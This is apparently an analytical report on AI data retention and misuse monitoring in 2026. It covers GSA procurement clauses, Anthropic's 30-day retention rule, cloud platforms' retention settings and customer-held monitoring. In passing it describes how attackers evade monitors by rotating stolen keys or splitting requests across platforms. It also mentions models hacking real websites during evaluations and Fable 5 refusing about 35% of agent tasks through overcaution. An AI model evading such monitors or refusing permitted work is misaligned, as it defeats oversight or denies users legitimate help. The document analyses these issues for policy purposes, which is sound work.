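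The industry group TechNet warned that the March rule could prevent security work and troubleshooting that require people to examine logs. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC, which campaign for privacy, civil liberties or democracy, raised a similar concern in their *Request for Comment* (2026). They supported limiting access to those who most need it, but thought the rule could hinder "routine safety and evaluation measures" and make it harder to catch a malfunctioning system. These groups have no product to improve with the government's data, so their support makes the concern more credible.

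The access limits would still let the benefits agency read its own employees' prompts. Both drafts require suppliers to provide tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processes government data, and to let agencies export their conversation histories. The agency could use these records and histories to look for misuse itself, though it would see only its own accounts.

### Keeping evidence and deleting data

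If a security incident involves government data, both drafts require suppliers to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days to support police investigations, compared with the usual 30 days for safety logs. This duty begins only after an incident and gives developers no right to store prompts in case they later become evidence.

When the contract ends, the supplier must delete all government data, including backups and "derivatives", and certify the deletion in writing. If classifier scores belong to the government, Anthropic would need the contracting officer's permission to keep them for up to seven years after a violation, as it usually does. Anthropic would face the same problem if an investigation were still open when the contract ended.

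The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that cloud providers can't immediately purge every backup and that a court may order a supplier to preserve data. The Business Software Alliance asks GSA to exempt data that suppliers keep for legal, security or resilience purposes. This exemption could let a developer keep security logs, but the developer might still have to show that it covers records of misuse against outsiders.

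### Developers who never signed

Agencies often buy software through a reseller or an integrator, so the model's developer may have no contract with the government. The March draft holds the contractor responsible for the developer's compliance and gives the clause priority over the developer's terms. For example, the contractor couldn't defend a breach of the clause by citing terms that let the developer store prompts for 30 days.

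In June, GSA wrote separate duties for the developer, the system's operator, the integrator and other service providers. The contractor must either put the relevant duties into its agreements with these companies or obtain an attestation that the companies have implemented them. It must also report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours.

Suppose the benefits agency's contractor wants to use a model whose developer insists on storing prompts. The contractor can ask the agency to authorise the storage, try to persuade the developer not to store them, or choose another model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement considers persuading the developer unrealistic, because major developers sell on standard terms they won't negotiate and don't issue attestations for individual contracts. The contractor would then be liable for a practice it couldn't change.

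This difficulty is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers may not know that a contractor is using their model. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties unworkable for these developers, and ACT, in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), asked GSA to exclude those that don't host a service. An exclusion would weaken data protection only slightly, since a developer that doesn't run the model never receives the agency's prompts. The limits on storage and human access would still apply to the operator, which does receive them.

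The June draft also bars suppliers from passing government data to companies that the contract doesn't authorise or that haven't taken on the relevant duties. A host couldn't send an agency's prompts to the developer for misuse analysis unless the developer met both conditions. The Business Software Alliance reads the draft as excluding any company outside the four roles altogether, which could rule out a specialist monitoring firm.

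The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 will stop the Pentagon from requiring clauses in commercial subcontracts unless they appear on a list that it has yet to publish. The Business Software Alliance warns that, under the same GSA contract, a developer might then have to follow the clause for civilian agencies' orders but not for the Pentagon's.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

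The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about which uses a supplier may forbid, not logging. Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Claude, and nearly a dozen quickly did, according to CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

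Courts have since reached different conclusions about two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

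An agency might extend that argument to safety monitoring, because a developer that can block requests or suspend accounts also has continuing influence over a system the agency relies on. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, but it may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company made this request on 13 October.

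## Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026

GSA's draft clause would let a customer restrict what a developer logs. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic instead began requiring customers of its two newest models to accept 30 days' storage of every prompt and output, on every platform that offered the models. This ended zero data retention (ZDR) for those models, even for companies that had negotiated it. Twelve weeks later, Anthropic offered ZDR again to some of those companies.

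The two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is generally available and has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to partners it has approved.

### How the rule came about

In February, Anthropic added data retention to its safety roadmap, a public list of goals. The original entry, now in *Previous goals* (2026), warns that giving every customer zero data retention (ZDR) "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts" and to learn from real-world use. Anthropic planned an internal report to help it decide which customers should get which retention terms, and finished it on 29 March.

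On 5 May, Anthropic decided not to set another dated goal, because it had already begun a "major project" to change retention for certain future models. Customers who read the roadmap therefore had five weeks' warning of a change, but didn't know what the change would be.

### The terms

The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers or for businesses on ordinary terms, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Customers that bought API access directly from Anthropic could turn on storage for one workspace, a subdivision of their account, and keep ZDR in the others. For example, a bank's programmers could use Fable 5 while its loan officers stayed on an older model with ZDR.

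lebovic (2026), in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, shared the help page that Anthropic published at launch. Under those terms, Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Employees could read a conversation only if Anthropic had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. The approved reviewers, whose every access went into a tamper-proof log, had to use tools that blocked exporting, copying and downloading. Eligible organisations could also manage their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data.

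By July, Anthropic had loosened this wording. Reviewers could now open a conversation flagged for "potential harm" rather than serious harm, and this was only one example of a permitted reason. The exception to deletion had widened from safety investigations to anything Anthropic's automated systems had flagged. Anthropic had also removed the passage about exporting and copying. Its practice may not have changed, but a lawyer who had approved the June terms would want to know which version applied. In November, Anthropic's page on Covered Models again limited the exception to safety investigations and legal duties, but described 30 days as a minimum.

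At launch, Anthropic promised not to use the stored data to train Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, according to VKTR. This promise seems to let Anthropic train misuse classifiers on customers' prompts, because those classifiers are safety tools. That would matter to a company that has assured its own clients that no supplier will train anything on their files.

### The argument for the rule

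Anthropic's argument depends on four claims:

1. Some attacks are visible only when somebody compares many requests.
2. Comparing them requires stored prompts and outputs.
3. Thirty days of storage is enough.
4. The developer has to hold the data.

The evidence is much better for the claim about attacks than for the claim about who must hold the data.

### Attacks spread over many requests

Even OpenAI, which opposes compulsory retention, accepts that some risks emerge only over several interactions. The most direct evidence comes from the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or API key (the password a company's software uses to reach the model) against that customer's systems, data or employees. Anthropic caught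 several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, describes similar thefts among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated between keys, so its requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests, and monitoring any single account would not have revealed the whole campaign. If a stolen key belongs to a customer with ZDR, the thief also gets that customer's privacy protections.

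### The operation against fifty organisations

The September report also describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, which targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. The targets included government agencies, hospitals and other health organisations, energy companies and retailers. The group took student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' names and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

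It used Claude for several lines of work at once, including break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments, malware development and a search for unknown flaws in security products. Teams of AI agents divided the tasks and saved notes so that later sessions could continue where earlier ones had stopped.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its account what first drew its attention to the group. Stored data almost certainly helped the investigation, because Anthropic could hardly have counted the targets or connected the lines of work without records from many sessions. But it might have first noticed the group without stored data, since some requests to write malware or break into a system are suspicious on their own, and a real-time classifier could have flagged those.

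The 30-day rule can't have helped catch this group, which used older Claude models that the rule didn't cover. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which somebody trained another model on Claude's outputs, none of the misuse cases in the September report involved Fable or Mythos. The cases support keeping logs in general, but they don't show how much Anthropic gained by extending storage to customers who previously had ZDR. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish how many campaigns ran through ZDR accounts and how many of those its classifiers missed.

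The lack of misuse cases on the newer models is weak evidence that the rule worked. Anthropic credits the models' other safeguards, which greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Fable 5 was also on sale for only part of the last three months the report covers, so attackers had less time to use it and Anthropic had less time to find them.

### Whether detection needs the text

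Brown and colleagues' monitor shows that comparing requests doesn't always require the full text of each one. Anthropic has a better case for keeping that text when a classifier has failed.

In a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models had access without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, according to rud.is. They exchanged about 133 million messages and answers with the models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording their flags, so a monitor that relied on stored scores would have had nothing to examine.

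Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could search them later with a newer model. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The conversations were contractors' rather than customers', but the search shows the main advantage of keeping text, which is that a developer can recheck it with a better classifier instead of relying on the old classifier's score.

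Human investigators also need the text, at least for now. Anthropic (2026) aims to investigate attacks with little or no human involvement by January 2027, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products.

Storing text doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all came from a category of internal traffic of which its monitor checked only 0.2%. Anthropic says on its Covered Models page that automated systems assess the customer data it retains, but not how thoroughly. A buyer who accepts the loss of privacy from a 30-day log could reasonably ask what share of the log those systems check.

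### Why 30 days

Anthropic doesn't explain on its help page why it chose 30 days, but it refers readers to a technical white paper for more on the threats it is concerned about. The period matches its usual deletion time for API data, so the rule largely put ZDR customers on the same terms as other customers.

The campaigns in the September report mostly fit within the 30-day retention period. One attacker targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, the ShinyHunters affiliates used their stolen key for three weeks, and the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month. A longer campaign can still be detected, because the log always contains its most recent 30 days. It can escape detection if the attacker works so slowly that no 30-day stretch looks suspicious.

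A 30-day retention period is much less useful for finding a developer's own mistakes. If Anthropic had deleted the contractors' transcripts after 30 days, it could have rechecked only about one of the eleven months. Similarly, thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had missed three incidents in which its models hacked real websites during evaluations. It found them only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

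Anthropic might catch nearly as many attackers if it kept logs for less than 30 days. It could test this by replaying known campaigns against logs of 7, 14, 30 and 90 days, then publish how many it would have caught with each. A bank's lawyers could then weigh the benefit of each extra week against the damage if somebody stole the logs.

### Who has to hold the log

Catching an attacker who rotates between stolen keys requires looking across customers, because each victim sees only its own account. A customer is also poorly placed to investigate misuse directed by its own management. These are good reasons for the developer to analyse the data, but its software can analyse data that another company stores.

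By July, Anthropic's help page already stated that retained data from Amazon's and Google's platforms would stay in those companies' clouds. In September, Anthropic also allowed retained data to stay in storage that customers control. The company still requires a log for monitoring but no longer insists on holding that log itself.

### Buyers' reactions

Anthropic's launch page included endorsements from two chief information security officers. Fermin Serna of Databricks, a data company that helps customers build AI agents with Anthropic's models, strongly supported the new safeguards. Matthew Kemmelhar of the payments company Stripe praised Anthropic's transparency about how it handled and retained data. Anthropic chose these quotations, so they don't show what most security chiefs thought.

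Stripe's later comments also suggest that it wanted more control. In Anthropic's September announcement, Stripe welcomed a replacement that would let it use the new models while keeping conversation logs in its own Amazon cloud account.

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention terms, out of concern for customer data and confidential information. Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was still selling Fable 5 to its own customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry. The two positions may be consistent, because Microsoft's customers can decide what to do with their own data, while its employees also handle information that belongs to other people.

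The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, refused to run its verified evaluation on Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation didn't want its private questions retained, and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing them over. Its own policy, not a law, already required a ZDR agreement from every provider whose models it tested on these questions, because a model that has seen them could score well without reasoning. Anthropic's promise not to train on stored data reduces that risk, but a copy could still leak.

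Some critics objected mainly to Anthropic changing the terms unilaterally. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* stressed that the new requirement overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated. A company could keep its old terms by staying with older models, so it lost nothing it was already using. But a company that had expected its agreement to cover future models learned that it didn't.

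Jun Park, chief executive of the AI training company hillclimb, was the first to notice the change, according to Mashable, and complained that there were "No exceptions." A commenter on lebovic's post objected that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases", and also pointed out that a coding agent can send the model nearly all of a company's code. A 30-day log of such an agent's work could therefore contain many more of the company's secrets than a log of employees' questions.

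Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned professionals in those fields to consider the change before giving Fable 5 another sensitive document. Keeping logs for 30 days doesn't automatically break the rules in any of these fields, but it can break a firm's promises to its clients.

### Three days on sale

On the evening of 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US export-control directive. Lutkus reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on all its platforms on 1 July, with the 30-day rule still in force. The directive was unrelated to retention, but it makes the rule's commercial effect much harder to measure.

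In the August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but it considered retention "essential" for detecting attacks spread over many requests. The following week, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system for monitoring its most advanced models without retaining business customers' data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI's pointed reference to "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

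No published figure shows how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. In his commentary on the risk report, thezvi mentions a "relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5", but retention is only one possible reason. Customers could use the model for only about 65 of the 84 days between its launch and 1 September, when Anthropic changed the policy. Some may have hesitated to build products on a model that had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. Microsoft's reported restriction had been public for only two days when the model became unavailable, so even that well-known case doesn't show how long a large buyer would have kept such a restriction in place.

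Other problems could have put buyers off. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of AI agents and handed them to an older model, often because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had planned to secretly reduce Fable 5's performance for users trying to train competing models, and that the company apologised after researchers protested.

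Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing customers with ZDR to customers on ordinary terms. The outage and the refusals affected both groups, but the retention rule changed the terms only for customers with ZDR. If those customers adopted Fable 5 much more slowly, and the gap had been smaller for earlier models, the rule would be the most likely explanation. The comparison would still miss companies that never became customers because of the rule.

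### Zero retention returns for some customers

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers about the design, and its discussions included every US bank classed as globally systemically important.

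Businesses did put pressure on Anthropic, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the result by presenting it as a reversal. Thirty-day storage remained the default for both model families, and the temporary ZDR offer covered only Fable. The Stack points out that under the replacement, customers would still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

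Anthropic limits the temporary arrangement to customers' own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude can extend it to their business users under separate terms. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can ask to be considered. In November, Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the offer. The practical differences are:

| Protection | Standard 30-day terms | Temporary ZDR |
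|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Applies | Applies |
| Real-time classifiers | Check all traffic | Check all traffic |
| Enforcement, such as suspending an account | Continues | Continues |
| Stored classifier results | Available | Available if Anthropic's usual ZDR terms apply |
| Comparison of stored prompts and outputs | Available | Lapses |
| Human review of flagged conversations | Available | Lapses unless an exception lets Anthropic save the text |
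| Rechecking earlier traffic after a classifier fails | Available for about 30 days | Lapses |

For these customers, Anthropic was therefore relying largely on checking each interaction and then discarding it, a kind of monitoring that its announcement called "not sufficient". Anthropic may have considered the extra risk acceptable because the arrangement was temporary and covered identifiable companies using the model internally. Limiting it to such companies makes it less likely that a customer is an attacker, but does little to protect a customer whose key is stolen.

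If a thief used a bank's key for three weeks, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with another victim's, Anthropic could still block individual requests and might notice an unusual number of classifier flags. Its usual ZDR terms let it store content where necessary to combat misuse, so it might also be able to save the thief's later conversations. But it couldn't recover the earlier ones to find out what the thief had done unless the bank had kept a copy.

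## Frontier models sold through cloud platforms

Many companies bought Anthropic's models from Amazon, Google or Microsoft so that Anthropic would never receive their data. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic and each cloud provider had to agree on who would store these customers' prompts and who would read the ones that looked dangerous. The three providers' terms differed, and Amazon's changed between June and October 2026.

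### Why buyers go through a cloud platform

Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records on AWS and already has a contract, a business associate agreement (BAA), and certificates and audit reports that its reviewers have accepted. It can reuse most of that work if it buys Claude through Bedrock rather than from Anthropic, which it would have to review as a new supplier. Microsoft advertises the same advantage for Foundry, arguing that most business AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, not the quality of the model. Customers who have promised to spend a certain sum on Azure can also count their Claude bill towards it.

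Bedrock also promised the hospital that model developers would never see customers' data. According to InfoQ, this promise got Bedrock through procurement, legal review and security questionnaires.

That promise leaves the developer with almost no view of misuse. If a thief used the hospital's AWS credentials to run an older Claude model, Anthropic couldn't read the prompts. AWS might not be able to review them later either. According to its current documentation, for example, AWS doesn't retain content from Claude Opus 4.8 under any setting. The only possible record would then be the hospital's own, if it had chosen to keep one.

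### How Bedrock applies a retention setting

AWS ranks Bedrock's retention modes from the strictest to the most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer allows | Can the customer use Claude Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|
| none | No storage | Only with special approval |
| default | Storage under the model's usual policy, without human review | No |
| aws_review | Storage, and reading by AWS staff if the developer requires it | Yes |
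| provider_data_share | Sharing with the developer, although AWS doesn't currently do this | Yes |

The mode a customer chooses sets the most data storage and sharing it will accept, and each model has a required minimum. AWS lists the modes that meet a model's minimum in a field called allowed_modes. For Fable 5, these are only aws_review and provider_data_share. For Opus 4.8, the field lists all four modes, so AWS stores nothing from that model even if the customer has chosen a permissive mode. A customer can therefore turn on aws_review for Fable 5 without AWS storing its Opus 4.8 traffic.

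A customer can set the mode for a whole account or for a project, which is a subdivision of an account. Either can also have the value "inherit", meaning that it has no setting of its own. AWS then works out which mode applies:

effective mode = first non-inherit value of (project → account → model default)

Suppose the hospital has set its account to none and left its project on inherit. A programmer asks Fable 5 to summarise a discharge letter, and AWS handles the request as follows:

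1. It checks the project, finds "inherit" and moves on to the account.
2. It finds "none" there, so the effective mode is none.
3. It compares this with Fable 5's allowed_modes, which don't include none.
4. It blocks the request and returns an error.

The error depends on which of Bedrock's two interfaces the programmer used. The bedrock-runtime interface, which checks the account and ignores projects, returns a ValidationException, a code for a request that breaks a rule. The bedrock-mantle interface lists Fable 5 as "unavailable" and gives a reason that names the retention mode.

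If Anthropic has approved the hospital for zero data retention (ZDR), AWS adds `none` to Fable 5's `allowed_modes` for that account. The same request then goes through without the hospital changing its settings.

Each setting applies to only one AWS region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. A hospital that turns on aws_review in Virginia will still get an error in Stockholm. This may explain a complaint in *Fable-5 via AWS Bedrock*, a post on the forum for the coding tool Cursor. The customer had turned on data sharing but still got the message "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model".

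Setting the account to none doesn't guarantee that nobody will use Fable 5. AWS checks the project's setting first, so anyone with permission to edit a project can switch it to aws_review and use the model there. The hospital's security team can prevent this with a service control policy, a rule that covers all of an organisation's AWS accounts. AWS publishes one that blocks setting an account or project to any mode other than none. It publishes another for organisations that accept storage but not human review, which blocks only the two most permissive modes.

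The first policy blocks new changes but leaves existing settings alone, so AWS overstates its effect by describing it as "ensuring no inference data is ever retained". A project already on `aws_review` would stay there, and an account on `inherit` would follow each model's default, which for most OpenAI models lets AWS store flagged requests. InfoQ's advice in June that teams deploy the policy to restore zero retention is incomplete for the same reason. The hospital would also have to set its accounts and projects to `none` in every region it uses.

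### Two accounts of where the data went

When AWS launched Fable 5 on 9 June, the model worked only in provider_data_share mode. AWS told customers that once they opted in, their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". In its 16 June documentation, AWS again said that it shared these customers' prompts and outputs with Anthropic, to be kept for up to 30 days.

Anthropic told the same customers on its help page that "retained data stays in AWS". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, noticed the conflict in the week of the launch. He suggested that both statements could be true if the data stayed in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. This explanation fits Anthropic's wording, but it fits AWS's only if data can "leave" a boundary without moving. Neither company had confirmed the explanation in writing.

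Farris considered Anthropic's access a bigger problem than the location of the files. If Anthropic could read prompts, it became a sub-processor, and customers had to revisit their data processing agreements and their legal basis for each use. Farris also objected that anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account with one command, and that AWS published the policy for blocking this only after launch. AWS also logged changes made through bedrock-mantle separately from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a customer's existing alarms could miss them. AWS later advised customers to keep Fable 5 in its own project.

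By 23 October, AWS had added aws_review to its documentation and labelled provider_data_share "legacy". It now said that its own staff did any human review, inside AWS, and that it "does not share your content with model providers today".

The date of the change is uncertain. On 31 July, AWS's technical reference page *PutAccountDataRetention* still listed the old modes without aws_review, though such pages can lag behind the service. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that on 2 September AWS removed a reference to a data processing addendum for transfers to Anthropic. The removal is consistent with AWS having stopped the transfers or being about to stop them, but doesn't prove either.

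AWS's documentation is also unclear about whether Anthropic received any prompts before the change, because "today" covers only the present. A hospital that used Fable 5 through Bedrock in July has two conflicting descriptions of what happened to its data, and would have to ask both companies. If it still uses provider_data_share, it has good reason to switch to aws_review, because the old setting could count as permission if AWS later shared data with Anthropic.

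A smaller problem is that AWS's current terms are inconsistent about which Fable 5 requests it may review. Its abuse-detection page limits possible human review to requests that a classifier has flagged, but its data-retention page states that AWS may review content "on any request". A customer's lawyer would want the contract to limit review to flagged requests.

### Google, Microsoft and GitHub

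The platforms' documentation from September to November 2026 gives these default terms for Fable 5 and its successors:

| Platform | Who stores prompts and outputs | Who may read flagged content | How the customer agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | Sets an account or project to aws_review |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google staff | Accepts an addendum for each project |
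| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Uses an Azure subscription without ZDR |
| GitHub Copilot | Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Has an administrator turn the model on |

Google classifies these models as "Advanced AI". Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google may store prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, combine them for safety analysis, and let authorised staff read them when necessary. In the version of 27 May, two weeks before Fable 5's launch, the limit was 60 days. The addendum overrides any earlier choice the customer made about logging. The logs stay in the region the customer selected, but the customer can't encrypt them with its own keys.

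Google's terms give Anthropic a larger role than AWS's do. In August, Google Cloud named only itself as running automated tools on the logs, but by 23 November it named "Google and Model Providers". Both versions of the terms require customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic states on its help page that retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. The sharing requirement and that statement could be compatible if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's cloud, but Google doesn't specify whether they do.

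Google also classifies OpenAI's newest models as Advanced AI on its platform. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google stores prompts and responses for these models in the United States for up to 30 days by default. OpenAI must approve any exemption, and a customer that already has zero data retention on OpenAI's own API has to apply again.

Google has less intrusive terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), the only one of its own models under its "Google Frontier Models" terms. It may log this model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Its software turns them into "anonymized shingles", short overlapping fragments that a program can compare to find similar texts. Google's staff are not allowed to read the logs of customers with a negotiated master agreement. Google says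 this arrangement meets "ZDR standards" (zero data retention), even though it can involve storing prompts for a month. A bank that requires ZDR could therefore approve Google's model and reject Claude, although both suppliers keep logs for the same length of time.

Microsoft runs the OpenAI models on its Foundry platform itself, but Anthropic operates the Claude models sold there and processes the data. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose Azure's or Anthropic's infrastructure for some Claude models, but the Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's. A hospital that buys Fable 5 through Foundry gets Microsoft's billing and login controls, but its prompts go to Anthropic.

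When a Claude model runs on Azure's infrastructure, Anthropic stores any retained prompts and outputs on Azure, including flagged ones for its reviewers, but keeps classifier scores and identifiers on its own systems. In July, InfoQ had interpreted Microsoft's documentation to mean that flagged content could leave Azure (*Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, 2026). InfoQ also quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbade Claude on Foundry because the service had an address in Sweden but the processing could happen anywhere. Zero retention wouldn't resolve that objection, because the bank cared where the model ran and who operated it.

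Anthropic has two legal roles in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depending on the model. For ordinary Claude models, it is Microsoft's sub-processor under Microsoft's data protection terms. For Fable 5, it is an independent processor under its own terms, and Microsoft warns administrators that Anthropic controls how the data is stored. Microsoft leaves Fable 5 off by default, so an employee can't bring a customer under Anthropic's terms just by picking a new model from a menu.

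GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, adds another company between the buyer and the developer. When GitHub (2026) introduced Fable 5 on 9 June, it told customers that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, while the other Claude models in Copilot stayed under zero data retention (ZDR). In July, GitHub listed AWS, Anthropic and Google as hosts of its Claude models but didn't specify which one served Fable 5, so a company checking where its source code would go had to ask.

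On 1 September, GitHub (2026) offered eligible enterprises zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until the end of the year. After that, these enterprises will need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to keep using the models.

### What the developer loses when the host reviews

A host that stores and reviews everything on its own platform can still miss a campaign that uses several platforms. In the earlier hypothetical example, a campaign of 200 requests drew an average of 12 classifier flags, and an alarm at 10 flags caught it 76% of the time. Suppose the attacker divides the requests equally among Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API. Even if each company perfectly links all the attacker's accounts on its own platform, it sees an average of only 4 flags, and its alarm has about a 0.8% chance of going off. The chance that at least one of the three companies raises an alarm is

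1 − (1 − 0.008)³ ≈ 2.4%.

The companies could recover much of the lost detection without exchanging prompts. If each host sent the developer its classifier scores and enough information to link accounts, the developer could add up the flags. Anthropic already gets scores and identifiers from the Claude models that run on Azure's infrastructure. AWS promises not to share prompts and outputs, but its documentation doesn't specify whether it tells Anthropic which accounts its classifiers have flagged.

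Anthropic also can no longer recheck old traffic by itself. If it discovered that a classifier had failed, it would have to ask AWS to search the Bedrock logs again before the 30 days ran out. Its investigators would also learn less about new attacks, because AWS's staff would read the traffic instead.

The host has some advantages over the developer. AWS sells models from many developers, so it could notice a customer using Claude to study a target and an OpenAI model to write the malware. Neither developer could see both activities. This works less well for most OpenAI models, because AWS keeps only their flagged traffic. If a thief uses one stolen AWS account, the host may be as well placed as the developer to spot the misuse. The lack of monitoring by the developer matters most when an attacker moves between clouds.

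### What the buyer gains

If AWS does the reviewing, the hospital doesn't have to let another company read its patients' data. In June, a Bedrock customer quoted by InfoQ asked whether Anthropic would sign a BAA, since the customer's existing one was with AWS. Under the current terms, Anthropic shouldn't receive any patient data through Bedrock, so the hospital shouldn't need a second agreement. It would still have to check that its BAA with AWS covers the new log. A software company with its own clients also benefits, because it doesn't have to add Anthropic to its list of sub-processors.

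Host review doesn't remove every objection. Farris worried that the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, could force Anthropic to hand over European customers' data. Amazon is an American company too, so this risk remains. A thief could also steal the log from AWS, just as from Anthropic.

A buyer that has promised its clients no outside storage still can't use aws_review. AWS offers zero data retention (ZDR) on these models to customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but only through 31 December 2026. After that, it intends to store all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days and plans to let them supply their own storage and encryption keys.

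## Monitoring data that the customer holds

AWS's plan to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys follows a design that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026. In customer-held monitoring, the developer's or host's software searches prompts and outputs for misuse, but the customer keeps them, or at least the keys to them. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August and planned to start rolling it out in September. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the public beta of EFS on 24 November. Both companies want to compare a customer's requests over time without keeping a log that their staff can read. Anthropic's 30-day rule had required such a log.

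### Following a request through each system

Suppose a bank sends loan files to Claude Fable 5.2 under EFS. A real-time classifier still checks each request. Anthropic then transfers the prompt and answer, which its documentation calls "Sealed Safety Data", to the bank's own cloud storage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

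Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs that somebody has stolen the bank's credentials, and AI agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect it from storage or through an API and feed it into the software it already uses for other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversation in the bank's own log.

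If the bank bought Claude through Bedrock or uses the version that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves that provider's environment. If the bank bought Claude elsewhere, Anthropic runs the monitoring.

OpenAI described two ways to store the content. It can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. OpenAI was still developing the second option in August, but its HIPAA guide now lists a setting called "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", so some version of that option appears to have reached customers.

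With either option, OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. If the customer wants to appeal, it can investigate in its own systems and choose what to show OpenAI.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
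|---|---|---|
| Where content sits | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer's account at Amazon or Google, with Azure storage planned |
| Who holds the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
| Who runs the monitoring software | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude |
| Period examined | "Related interactions" | A "rolling window" |
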